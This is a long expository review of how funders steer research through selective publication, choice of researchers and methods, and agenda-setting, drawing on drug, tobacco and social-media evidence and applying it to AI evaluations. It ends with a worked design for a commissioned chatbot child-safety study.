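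### Advocacy funders and wary regulators

These equations don't depend on profit, so they apply equally to a campaign group or charity that shares only alarming results. But the simulated propagandist always promotes the wrong answer. An advocacy funder might be right, in which case its selective sharing would bring policymakers to the right answer sooner.

That defence is weaker than it looks, because the model allows only two answers and so can't represent exaggeration. The campaigner in the chatbot example correctly claims that the product fails but is off by a factor of two on the failure rate, which a regulator needs to know when choosing between a warning label and a ban. The funder also can't be sure in advance that it is right, and that uncertainty is supposed to be the reason for doing the research.

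The result depends most on the assumption that policymakers are naive. They treat the propagandist's reports as a fair sample and never ask why all of them point the same way. They may also count a study twice, once when they hear about it from the scientist who ran it and again when they hear about it from the propagandist. Removing the double counting reduced the propagandist's influence, particularly on policymakers who consulted many scientists, but did not change the overall pattern.

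A real regulator would probably be warier. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a reader who knows that the sender may be hiding evidence. The sender announces one study and publishes the result, whatever it is. It may then run more studies in private and disclose only the results it likes. The reader doesn't know how many private studies the sender can run.

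In a simplified version of their main example, a regulator refuses a product if it thinks the chance that the product is safe is below 1/3, approves it fully above 2/3, and approves it with restrictions in between. After the company's announced study, the regulator puts this chance at 1/2. If the company could then secretly run a decisive second study, it would publish the result only if the product was safe. Let q be the regulator's estimate of the chance that the company could run such a study. If the regulator hears nothing more, it should lower its estimate that the product is safe to (1 − q) ÷ (2 − q). When q is above 1/2, this estimate is below 1/3 and the regulator refuses the product, even if the company had no means of running a second study.

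Secrecy can therefore hurt the funder as well as the regulator. Dai and colleagues prove that when the reader (here, the regulator) is uncertain enough about how many studies the sender (the funder) could run, and the sender would gain from hiding some, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running no more. If the reader knows the maximum number, the sender can avoid this loss by publishing that many results, which proves that it has hidden none. A complete register of studies offers similar proof, so an honest funder should want one.

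The register has to include trial runs, though. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that a technology company can try out designs on its own data before it registers a study, so outsiders can't tell from preregistration alone how many tests the company ran. AI developers can likewise test their own models in private as often as they like.

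Regulators also need some skill to account for selective publication. They can correct for it if they know the rule that determines which results are published, but they may do badly if they just discount sources they distrust. In the simulations in *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017), agents who discounted evidence from sources they distrusted settled into groups with stable opposing beliefs, even though they were gathering evidence and would have benefited from being right.

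### Funding researchers whose methods suit the funder

Even if every large study were registered, a funder could still choose which researchers to fund. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a case from cardiology. Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so many cardiologists thought that drugs to suppress them would save lives. They disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks.

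Drug companies mostly paid for the quick method. After Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began stricter trials, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal and sat on advisory panels for the US drug regulator. His methods were the same before and after he took company money. The quick method became the default, even among researchers without industry funding. In 1989, a large randomised trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

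To check that this could happen without corrupting anyone, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers whose beliefs and choice of experiments never respond to who pays them. They started from the same kind of model as the propagandist study and made three changes:

- Researchers differ in how many trials they run per round, from 50 to 100 at the start.
- Each has a personal method, which makes a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. The researcher's apparent success rate comes from a normal distribution around the true rate, and its variance σ² measures how much methods differ across the field.
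- Researchers sometimes leave, and each newcomer copies the method of someone already there. The chance of copying researcher j is E_j ÷ ΣE, where E_j is the number of trials that j runs per round and ΣE is the total for all the possible teachers.

In the simulation, leaving patients untreated succeeds 50% of the time, and giving them the drug succeeds 45% of the time. The company funds any researcher whose method makes the drug look more than 48% successful, and each funded researcher can then run F extra trials per round.

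The extra trials add to the evidence that colleagues see and also make newcomers more likely to copy the method. Suppose each of 19 possible teachers runs 75 trials, and the company funds another 100 for each of five of them. The money raises a newcomer's chance of copying one of those five from 26% to 45%, and each newcomer who does so may then qualify for funding as well.

The more the company spent, the less often the simulated researchers settled on the right answer. Variety in their methods made this worse, and it did some harm even without company money, because some researchers happened to use methods that made the drug look better than it was. When everyone used the same method, the company had no influence because it had nobody to favour.

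Whether independent funding corrects this distortion depends on how the funder chooses researchers. To their model, Holman and Bruner added a public agency that funds anyone who runs at least 75 trials per round. Half of all new researchers meet that standard unaided, and 90% do with 20 extra trials funded by the company. The agency therefore gives more money to researchers the company has already picked. The simulated field did better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging applicants, a policy that significantly improved the field's accuracy.

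An agency can ignore company-funded work only if it knows which work that is. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand recipients of the company's awards or fellowships, yet only 472 publications by independent academics acknowledge funding from Meta. People and papers aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests much of the funding goes undeclared.

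The simulated company knows each researcher's bias exactly, which no real funder could. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, built a version in which the company has to learn from experience. It starts with no information about 100 researchers and becomes more likely to fund those who deliver favourable results. Its funding still prevented agreement on the truth, and when methods varied enough, it led the field to the wrong answer.

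When a second funder chose researchers at random, methods had to vary more before the company could win. This is some support for awarding grants by lottery. But only funded researchers produce evidence in this version of the model, so a company that is the only funder controls all new research from the start, and adding any second funder would look helpful by comparison. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did not compare the lottery with ordinary merit-based grants. Most real research lotteries screen proposals for quality first, and company money could give applicants an advantage at that stage.

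### Choosing methods in AI research

The selection model applies to an advocacy funder at least as well as to a company, since foundations openly look for researchers who share their concerns. AI testing also offers many methods to choose from. A chatbot can try to persuade someone without succeeding, so a charity worried about manipulation might prefer to count attempts, as FAR.AI's test does, while a company might prefer to measure changes of mind. Both could fund careful, honest researchers and get very different answers. Each funder's influence on the field would depend on its share of the funding, and in a small specialty a single charity's share could be large.

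Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that this kind of selection is already happening in research on technology companies. In one collaboration between Meta and academics, the two academic leads already had ties to the company and had to choose colleagues from an earlier Meta project. Meta also had to approve the experimental designs. These conditions make selection possible, but they don't show that any particular finding was wrong.

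A funder can also choose which statistical standard to apply. Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold, p < 0.1, in a study of the platform's benefits to well-being. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) The studies of possible harms around the 2020 US election corrected for the number of comparisons they made, which is stricter. One of them found a drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after. This counted as not significant, but it would have passed the threshold Meta had used for benefits. Either standard is defensible if a researcher applies it consistently.

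Larger studies do not prevent this. They reduce the effect of chance, but a method that makes a product look better than it is will do so however many trials are run. The propagandist model implies that a budget is best spent on one large study, but the selection model implies that relying on one method is risky. A regulator could compromise by commissioning a few large studies that use different methods and publishing them all.

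Holman and Bruner's simulated researchers also keep the same methods while they stay in the field, and nobody runs a test that would show whose method is misleading. Researchers in cardiology did run such a test, and many of those who led it had taken industry money. An equivalent test for AI manipulation would check whether the chatbots that most often try to persuade people are also the ones that change people's minds.

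## Comparisons of studies by who paid for them

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have measured how often medical studies favour the companies that pay for them. A funding effect is a tendency for studies to favour the interests of whoever paid for them. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers usually collect the trials of a class of drugs, sort them by funder, and count how many in each group favour the drug. Medicine suits this method because most trial reports declare their funding, and trials in one area are often similar enough to compare.

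### Drug and device trials

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers of this kind, covering more than 8,000 trials, in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Cochrane is an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review reports risk ratios, where

risk ratio = share of company-funded studies with some feature ÷ share of other studies with it

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers |
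| --- | --- | --- |
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding (hiding who got which treatment) | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |

If half of the other studies favour the product, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that 63.5% of the company-funded ones do. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. Only four papers covered harms, so the true effect there could be large in either direction. Nineteen papers also compared the size of the benefit by funder, but they reported it in ways too different to combine.

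People sometimes exaggerate this result. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) summarizes a talk by Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, and describes company-funded studies as "about 30 times more likely" to report significant benefits. The actual increase is about 30%.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found the same pattern in newer data from 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. The study reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which sounds much bigger than the equivalent risk ratio of 1.15 because odds (favourable trials to unfavourable ones) rise steeply when nearly every trial is favourable. Whether the full protocol was available made no clear difference to how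 often results favoured the sponsor. Much-cited trials are probably more successful than average, so the percentages are a poor guide to company-funded trials in general.

### Why quality checks miss the difference

Reviewers of medical evidence routinely check trials for known sources of bias: whether chance decided who got which treatment, whether patients dropped out, and whether doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug (blinding). Company-funded trials did as well as others on most of these checks and better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks can't explain the bias.

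Sterne (2013), discussing whether reviewers should mark trials down for company funding, noted that drug companies tend to employ experienced professionals who follow detailed procedures. The main problems, in Sterne's view, are that companies can leave out inconvenient outcomes, withhold whole studies, or compare the drug with a weak alternative. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview reporting that the comparison group in most company-funded trials got a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be run faultlessly and still not show whether the new drug beats the best existing one.

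The Cochrane review found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes, but selective reporting is hard to detect from published papers. Bero's group had to use internal company documents to study 19 trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, and found that seven had never been published. In some published trials, a statistically significant outcome had replaced the planned one.

An AI developer can likewise test a new safeguard against no safeguard instead of the best existing one. A regulator that checked only whether the developer ran the test properly would miss this.

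### Whether companies simply back good products

A funding effect doesn't prove that money changed any result. Companies decide which drugs to put through expensive trials, and they have good reason to choose ones that did well in earlier tests. Suppose every trial reports the truth, half of the drugs that public agencies test work, and 63.5% of the drugs that companies test work. The risk ratio is then 0.635 ÷ 0.5 = 1.27, the same as in the Cochrane review, without any bias. This is an example of confounding, in which the two groups of studies differ in something besides the funder, here the quality of the drugs, that affects the results.

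Good drugs would explain good results, but they don't easily explain why the conclusions of company-funded papers agree less often with the papers' own results, or the unpublished gabapentin trials.

Literature reviews are a cleaner test of a funder's influence, because everyone who reviews a question can read the same studies. Bero and a colleague compared reviews of the health effects of second-hand smoke, taking into account their topic, year and whether they had been peer reviewed. Only the funder was associated with the conclusion. According to the National Academies, reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were almost 90 times more likely to conclude that second-hand smoke was harmless. That figure is probably an odds ratio, since a risk ratio of 90 would mean that no more than about 1% of the other reviews reached this conclusion.

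*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* applies the same approach to reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the ten funded by governments or private non-profits. The two groups had similar risk-of-bias scores. The estimated risk ratio is 7.5, but with so few reviews the true value could be anywhere from about 1 to 52.

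Confounding also affects studies by campaign groups. A group that tests the chatbots parents have complained about will probably find more failures than a regulator that picks chatbots at random, even if both test them perfectly. The group's reason for picking a chatbot doesn't matter if the regulator is building a case against that chatbot. But a legislator who took the group's failure rate as typical of all chatbots would overestimate the problem.

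### Topics that suit the payer

The evidence on how funding affects the choice of research topics comes from more varied kinds of study. Bero and her colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects research agendas. Nineteen compared the topics of company-funded and other research, seven drew on internal company documents, and ten asked researchers about their experience. Companies tended to fund research on products and activities that could be sold. The internal documents also showed companies reshaping whole fields of research to support their legal and policy positions.

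In one set of projects sponsored by food companies, 40% dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% with highly processed food. Gambling companies have likewise tended to fund research on the psychology and genetics of addicts. This is agenda steering, even though companies have an obvious reason to study what they sell and lack of exercise does harm people's health. If nobody pays for research on the other questions, regulators will read far more about exercise than about food.

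Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction". The research can be accurate and even important, but it draws attention to causes other than the product. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer, for example, and fossil fuel companies sponsored work on people's carbon footprints.

The tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research used research both as a distraction and as evidence in court cases. Its peer-reviewed projects, which made up most of its work, covered subjects such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improved the air, and none dealt with second-hand smoke. The court evidence came from a smaller set of projects that did deal with second-hand smoke and were not peer-reviewed. Anyone who judged the centre by its published papers would have found little to object to.

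Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies distract by directing attention to users. Facebook produced a study suggesting that users' own choices contributed more to polarisation than its algorithm did. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or helped with research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. Restrictions on data also push independent researchers towards studying users, because companies have sometimes let them see what users post but rarely how the platform decides what to show.

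The way researchers measure harm can have a similar effect. In many experiments on social media, people give it up for a few weeks. If polarisation or depression builds up over years, a short break will probably not reverse it, and the experiment will underestimate the harm. When Twitter studied fact-checking notes written by its users, it measured how much less people shared a post after a note appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the notes reduced total sharing by much less than the published figure.

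Most of these examples were selected by critics of the industry, so they don't show how common the practice is. They also don't show that companies intended to distract anyone, since a platform's staff may study users simply because they have user data.

### AI papers with company funding

For AI, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured how much company-funded research there is and how much attention it gets. With two colleagues, they took 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified funders mainly from the acknowledgements. Company funding rose from 4% of papers in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The figures for 2018 to 2022 are:

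| Declared funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The h5-index is the largest number h for which h papers from the five years have at least h citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of those with public or non-profit funding and 2% of the rest. These percentages match the h5-index divided by the number of papers, a calculation that favours small groups. To see why, suppose that two groups have the same citation rates, and that in both of them the share of papers with at least c citations is A ÷ c, for some constant A. In a group of n papers, h is then the number for which

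n × A ÷ h = h, so h = √(nA) and h ÷ n = √(A ÷ n)

A group five times as large would have less than half the percentage, even if its papers were just as successful. Medians are a fairer comparison, and company-funded papers are still well ahead by that measure.

Funding explains little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 and took this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%. Companies may also attract well-known researchers, and they release software and datasets that other papers have to cite.

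The other differences are small. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers 2 percentage points more than the average for all types of funding. Gnewuch and Ruas call this insularity, but the preference for citing the same type was even stronger among publicly funded papers and unfunded papers. The work cited by company-funded papers was about three months newer on average than that cited by unfunded papers (4.79 years old against 5.03). Company-funded papers also cited a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77% of their citations going to their ten most-cited fields, against 72% for unfunded papers.

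Sorting papers by funder also has weaknesses. The researchers counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so the category includes more than the technology giants of the title. A paper by a company's own staff that acknowledges no funder may have been counted as unfunded. Other researchers leave company money out of their acknowledgements. The study cites earlier research in which 59% of the papers on ethics and society in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. That is much higher than the roughly 10% of conference papers that declare company funding, though having a financial tie is a looser test than receiving money for the paper.

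Citations show whose work gets attention, but not whether company-funded papers reach conclusions that suit the company. The database's fields, such as linguistics and signal processing, are also too broad to show whether company funding leads researchers to switch from one safety topic to another. A study of the funding effect in AI safety would need to compare papers on one question, such as how often chatbots manipulate users, and record each paper's funder and answer.

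### White hat bias

Researchers can also distort evidence because they think the cause is good. In *White hat bias*, Cope and Allison (2009) named this after the heroes of Western films. They looked at how later papers described two studies of sugary drinks and obesity. Both studies had significant results on some measures of weight but not on others, so anyone citing them could choose which results to mention.

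According to FoodNavigator-USA's *Study claims obesity research is distorted* (2009), Cope and Allison reviewed 165 papers that cited the first study and 41 that cited the second. The economist Jayson Lusk, in *Do Scientists Mislead?*, quotes the main findings:

| How later papers described the evidence that cutting sugary drinks helps | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exaggerated it | 84.3% | 66.7% |
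| Understated it | 3.5% | 0% |
| Described it accurately | 12.7% | 33% |

The 3.5% was four papers, so the percentages for the first study must come from about 114 papers, not all 165. Cope and Allison also had to use their own judgement to decide what counted as misleading. Both had received money from food and drink companies, among others, and Cope had just taken a job at a soy ingredients company. Allison told FoodNavigator-USA that his industry contacts had not prompted the research. If funding can influence findings, these ties are a reason to want someone else to repeat the count, but they don't make it wrong. The imbalance is also too large to disappear if a few disputed papers were reclassified.

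The reason for the imbalance is less certain than the count. *White hat bias*, an entry in the online Catalog of Bias, describes 437 articles that cited a trial of remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug. Of these, 55.8% mentioned only benefits and 6.4% only harms. The entry groups this with white hat bias but says ordinary optimism may have contributed. Hope for a company's drug produced much the same kind of imbalance as hostility to sugary drinks, so perhaps authors prefer to cite positive findings, whoever benefits.

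Cope and Allison counted how researchers described evidence, but didn't compare researchers by who had paid them. Their figures suggest that a whole field can lean one way, but can't show whether money from a campaign group makes it lean further.

### Evidence on advocacy and public-interest funders

*Source of bias in sugar-sweetened beverage research* (2018) compares white hat bias with industry bias in 133 articles on sugary drinks and health from 2001 to 2013. Among independent studies, 82% reached a strong or qualified conclusion that the drinks were harmful, compared with 7% of those with industry ties. The odds ratio for a weak or null conclusion was 57, with an interval from 7 to 462. Studies with industry ties were about 5 times as likely to reach such a conclusion (roughly 93% ÷ 18%), which is still a very large difference.

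This difference alone doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The study attributes it to industry bias, which is plausible because the scientific consensus moved towards harm during those years. But any white hat bias in the independent studies would have widened the same gap. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who review evidence, uses the odds ratio of 57 to argue that industry bias overwhelms white hat bias. The study doesn't support that conclusion, because it measured only the total difference between the groups.

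The same difficulty affects most of the research on the funding effect. The Cochrane review compared industry funding with all other funding, mostly from governments and non-profits. The study of sweetener reviews also grouped governments with private non-profits. A charity with no position on sweeteners and one that campaigns against them would count as the same kind of funder, so the results would not show any difference between them.

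Research on public consultations compares evidence by who submitted it, not by who funded it. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (2017) examines the evidence that supporters and opponents of US limits on flavoured e-cigarettes sent to the regulator. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* counts 442 sources in 57 submissions to a similar consultation in New Zealand. Peer-reviewed research made up 64% of the sources that health organisations cited and 37% of those that industry cited. Sources with ties to the tobacco industry made up 4.3% and 15.5%, respectively.

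These figures, like the similar ones for American comments on AI, are reassuring about the quality of the individual sources, but they can't show whether a group cited only sources that supported its case.

*‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’* examined 74 pieces of evidence that tobacco companies cited in response to a British consultation on plain cigarette packs. Of the 35 pieces with industry connections, 32 dealt with packaging, but none had been peer reviewed. Only 9 of the 38 independent pieces dealt with packaging. Whoever commissions research on a proposed rule can supply the evidence regulators most need, but also has the most to gain from a convenient answer.

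The evidence on advocacy funders is therefore much thinner than the evidence on companies. Studies of companies' influence cover thousands of trials, while the case against advocacy funders rests largely on citation habits and analogy. This doesn't show that advocacy funders are unbiased, because most comparisons had no way of detecting their influence.

In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Quinn Grundy argue that everyone has beliefs and experiences, but company money amplifies one set of interests across a whole field. At the workshop, Bero rejected the idea that being a vegetarian could bias a nutrition researcher as much as industry funding does, and saw papers that stress such personal interests as a possible sign of industry involvement.

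A researcher's opinions should not be treated like a payment from a drug company, but funding from advocacy groups may still influence research. A foundation that campaigns for stricter AI rules and pays for AI safety research can also publicise its views widely. It makes no profit from the results, but researchers who want another grant have a reason to care what it thinks of them. Measuring the effect would require comparing studies of the same product funded by companies, governments, charities without a policy position, and charities that campaign.

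## Safeguards for commissioned research and tests of whether they work

Whoever commissions a study can include terms in the agreement that make it harder for anyone, including the funder, to distort the results. Researchers in medicine and psychology have tested several such terms. The evidence is uneven, and none of the tests involved AI.

### Publishing the plan in advance

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by a US government institute. The main outcome was registered in advance for none of the 30 trials published before 2000, but for all 25 published later, on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. The treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57%) but only 2 of the later ones (8%).

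Registration stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and then presenting the most favourable one as the main result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their investigators had been free to present that as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 would have looked successful, which is close to the share among the earlier trials.

But the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000, such as improvements in ordinary heart care, which make it harder for a new treatment to add anything. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparison treatments as the cause, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. Many of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure or artery width, which may be easier to improve than survival. But among the trials they list whose main outcome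 was death or a clinical event, the treatment helped in 7 of 14 before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards, so the drop remains.

Registration probably explains part of it, but 55 trials are too few to tell how much. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome, so 8% may have been unusually low.

### Reviewing the plan before there are results

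In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the question and methods before the results exist, and the journal decides then whether to publish. This review can catch a bad plan, which registration alone does not. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

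A little arithmetic shows which figure is easier to believe. If t is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and power is the chance that a study detects a true effect, then

share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

where 0.05 is the usual rate of false alarms. With t at 60% and power at 70%, this gives 44%. To reach 96%, psychologists would have to test nothing but true hypotheses and detect 96% of them. Yet studies in psychology are notorious for their low power, as Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, pointed out.

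The main weakness of the comparison is that researchers chose the format themselves. They may have used registered reports for ideas they doubted, which would lower the share of positive results without any change in honesty. The gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

A commissioner can do this without a journal if, before testing starts, it sends the plan to outside reviewers and commits to publication.

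### Giving the same data to several teams

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 footballers and asked them whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Each team chose its own method, received comments from other teams and could revise its analysis.

Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency and nine did not. The odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly fewer red cards for darker-skinned players) to 2.93. This range exaggerates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates had very wide margins of error and 22 of the 29 fell between 1.10 and 1.48. Still, a commissioner who hired one of these teams at random would have had a 31% chance of being told that there was no clear effect. If the commissioner had hired three teams, there would have been a 67% chance that they disagreed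 about significance, which would at least have alerted the commissioner to the problem.

The teams' initial beliefs, their expertise and other analysts' ratings of their methods explained little of the spread in results. Silberzahn and colleagues add that preregistration would not have prevented the spread, since the teams would have registered different plans. Preregistration also would not stop a funder from hiring a team whose method suits the funder, as drug companies did with the heart-rhythm researchers.

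This was one question about one set of observational records, and teams could choose which of many variables to include. Teams analysing a randomised experiment would have fewer choices and would probably agree more. Any fault in the data collection would also affect all their results.

### Declaring who paid

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American doctors to judge summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or nobody as the funder. Compared with naming nobody, naming a company lowered the odds of a better rating for rigour (odds ratio 0.63), confidence in the results (0.71) and willingness to prescribe (0.68). Naming a company rather than the NIH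 also lowered the odds of a better rating for willingness to prescribe (0.52).

The doctors discounted good company trials by about the same proportion as bad ones. That could be sensible, because a summary doesn't reveal problems such as withheld data. But it is unclear how large the discount should be, as The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* pointed out.

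The participants also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about disclosure, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), so they may have been unusually suspicious. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) hid the purpose of their experiment from 354 French GPs, who each read one of 75 real abstracts. Naming the company that funded the trial changed average confidence by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale (interval −0.6 to 1.0), and adding the authors' financial ties made little difference either. The experiment was designed to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest drop in confidence. Disclosure also made no clear difference in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists.

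Disclosure does not prevent agenda steering or result steering. At best it gives readers a reason to look for them, and it is unclear from these experiments whether most readers do. The experiments also covered only drug companies, so a regulator might react quite differently to a campaign group's name.

### What changes with AI models

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue in *Reproducibility* that AI research should adopt preregistration, larger samples and the publication of negative results, so that policymakers can tell sound findings from noise. AI conferences and journals do not currently require preregistration. Larger samples should be easier to get than in medicine, because most AI studies need no volunteers. Their argument is based on other sciences, and they do not test whether these measures would improve AI research.

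One difference is that AI researchers make many of the important choices before they have any data to analyse, including the wording of the prompt, how much randomness the model uses, the scoring rule and the testing software. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran three small open models through five tests of bias, truthfulness and similar behaviour, using up to 48 combinations of settings taken from existing practice. On every test, changing only the settings could reverse which of two models did better. On a test of needless refusals, it could produce all six possible rankings of the three models.

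Li and colleagues also ran one model through three popular software packages. Its scores differed by about 22 percentage points on two of the tests, partly because the packages scored different things under the same name. The study used small models compressed to run on ordinary computers, and scores for the best current models may vary less. Even so, a funder that wanted a particular ranking might be able to get it without falsifying anything. Registering the settings stops researchers from trying dozens and reporting one, but a funder may already know which settings produce the ranking it wants. The plan should require researchers to test under several settings and report all the results.

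Unlike a drug in a trial, a chatbot can also change during the study, because the company can update it overnight. Outside review of the plan might take longer than a model stays on the market. It therefore makes more sense to register a rule for choosing the model, such as "the free version that new users get on the first day of testing", than to name a specific model. Testers should also record how they accessed the model. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research group Epoch AI found that the service used for access causes the widest swings in scores.

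Current record-keeping falls well short of this. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public test results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was always empty, although this may mean only that the sources don't record such links.

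The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who work on AI testing, has designed a common format for results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes its five parts: the source of the result, the model and how testers accessed it, the settings, the scores and what they mean, and, optionally, every prompt and answer. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so corrections appear alongside it. The format can help explain why two tests differ, though it won't make them agree. For example, other researchers had reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for one model on the same test and traced the gap to different testing software.

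### A worked commission

Suppose a consumer group that favours regulation pays a university to test whether chatbots give children dangerous advice. The contract could include these terms:

| Clause | Steering it prevents | Steering it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The university picks chatbots and scenarios by a published rule | Result steering through hand-picked prompts | Agenda steering, since the group chose the topic |
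| It runs the same scenarios with adult users and a search engine | Result steering by blaming chatbots for a risk that exists anyway | Result steering through a badly chosen comparison |
| It fixes the sample size in advance | Result steering by stopping when the numbers look bad enough | Result steering through a biased method |
| Graders don't know which chatbot or user they are judging | Result steering through graders' expectations | Result steering through the definition of "dangerous" |
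| Companies get notice only after testing ends | Result steering by companies that fix the test cases first | Companies can fix those cases before publication and call the study outdated |
| The university may publish without permission | Result steering by veto or delay | Either kind, through researchers' hopes of another grant |
| It archives every prompt and answer | Result steering by dropping awkward conversations | Selective quotation from the archive |
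| It publishes unwelcome results by a fixed date | Result steering by silence | Agenda steering in what the group publicises or funds next |

"Are chatbots dangerous for children?" is too vague to test. The university could ask how often the five chatbots that children use most give a user who claims to be 13 advice that paediatricians consider likely to cause serious injury. It should draw the scenarios at random from a source such as a children's helpline's records, because complaints to the consumer group would exaggerate the failure rate. Outside reviewers would check the plan. The university would then register it, along with any trial runs and any earlier tests the group had paid for.

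Comparing the results with those for adult users shows whether the chatbots are more careful with children, and comparing them with a search engine's results shows what children would find without a chatbot. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 4% of conversations and the search engine returned it in 6% of searches, restricting chatbots could send children to something worse.

For the sample size, suppose the university wants to be able to detect a failure rate of 4% with children (p₁) against 2% with adults (p₂). The number of conversations it needs with each kind of user is

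n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The answer is about 1,140. Testing five chatbots gives five chances of a false alarm, and correcting for that raises the number to about 1,700, or 17,000 conversations in all. The conversations are cheap to generate, but one grader would need 850 hours to read them at three minutes each.

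The university should reach that number by collecting more scenarios rather than repeating the same ones. If it runs 170 scenarios ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3, each conversation counts as only 1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 27%, of an independent one for estimating a chatbot's failure rate. The 1,700 conversations are therefore equivalent to about 460 independent ones.

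The study should run the child and adult conversations in random order, so that a chatbot update partway through affects both equally. Repeating a small fixed set of prompts at the start and end would help show whether a chatbot had changed.

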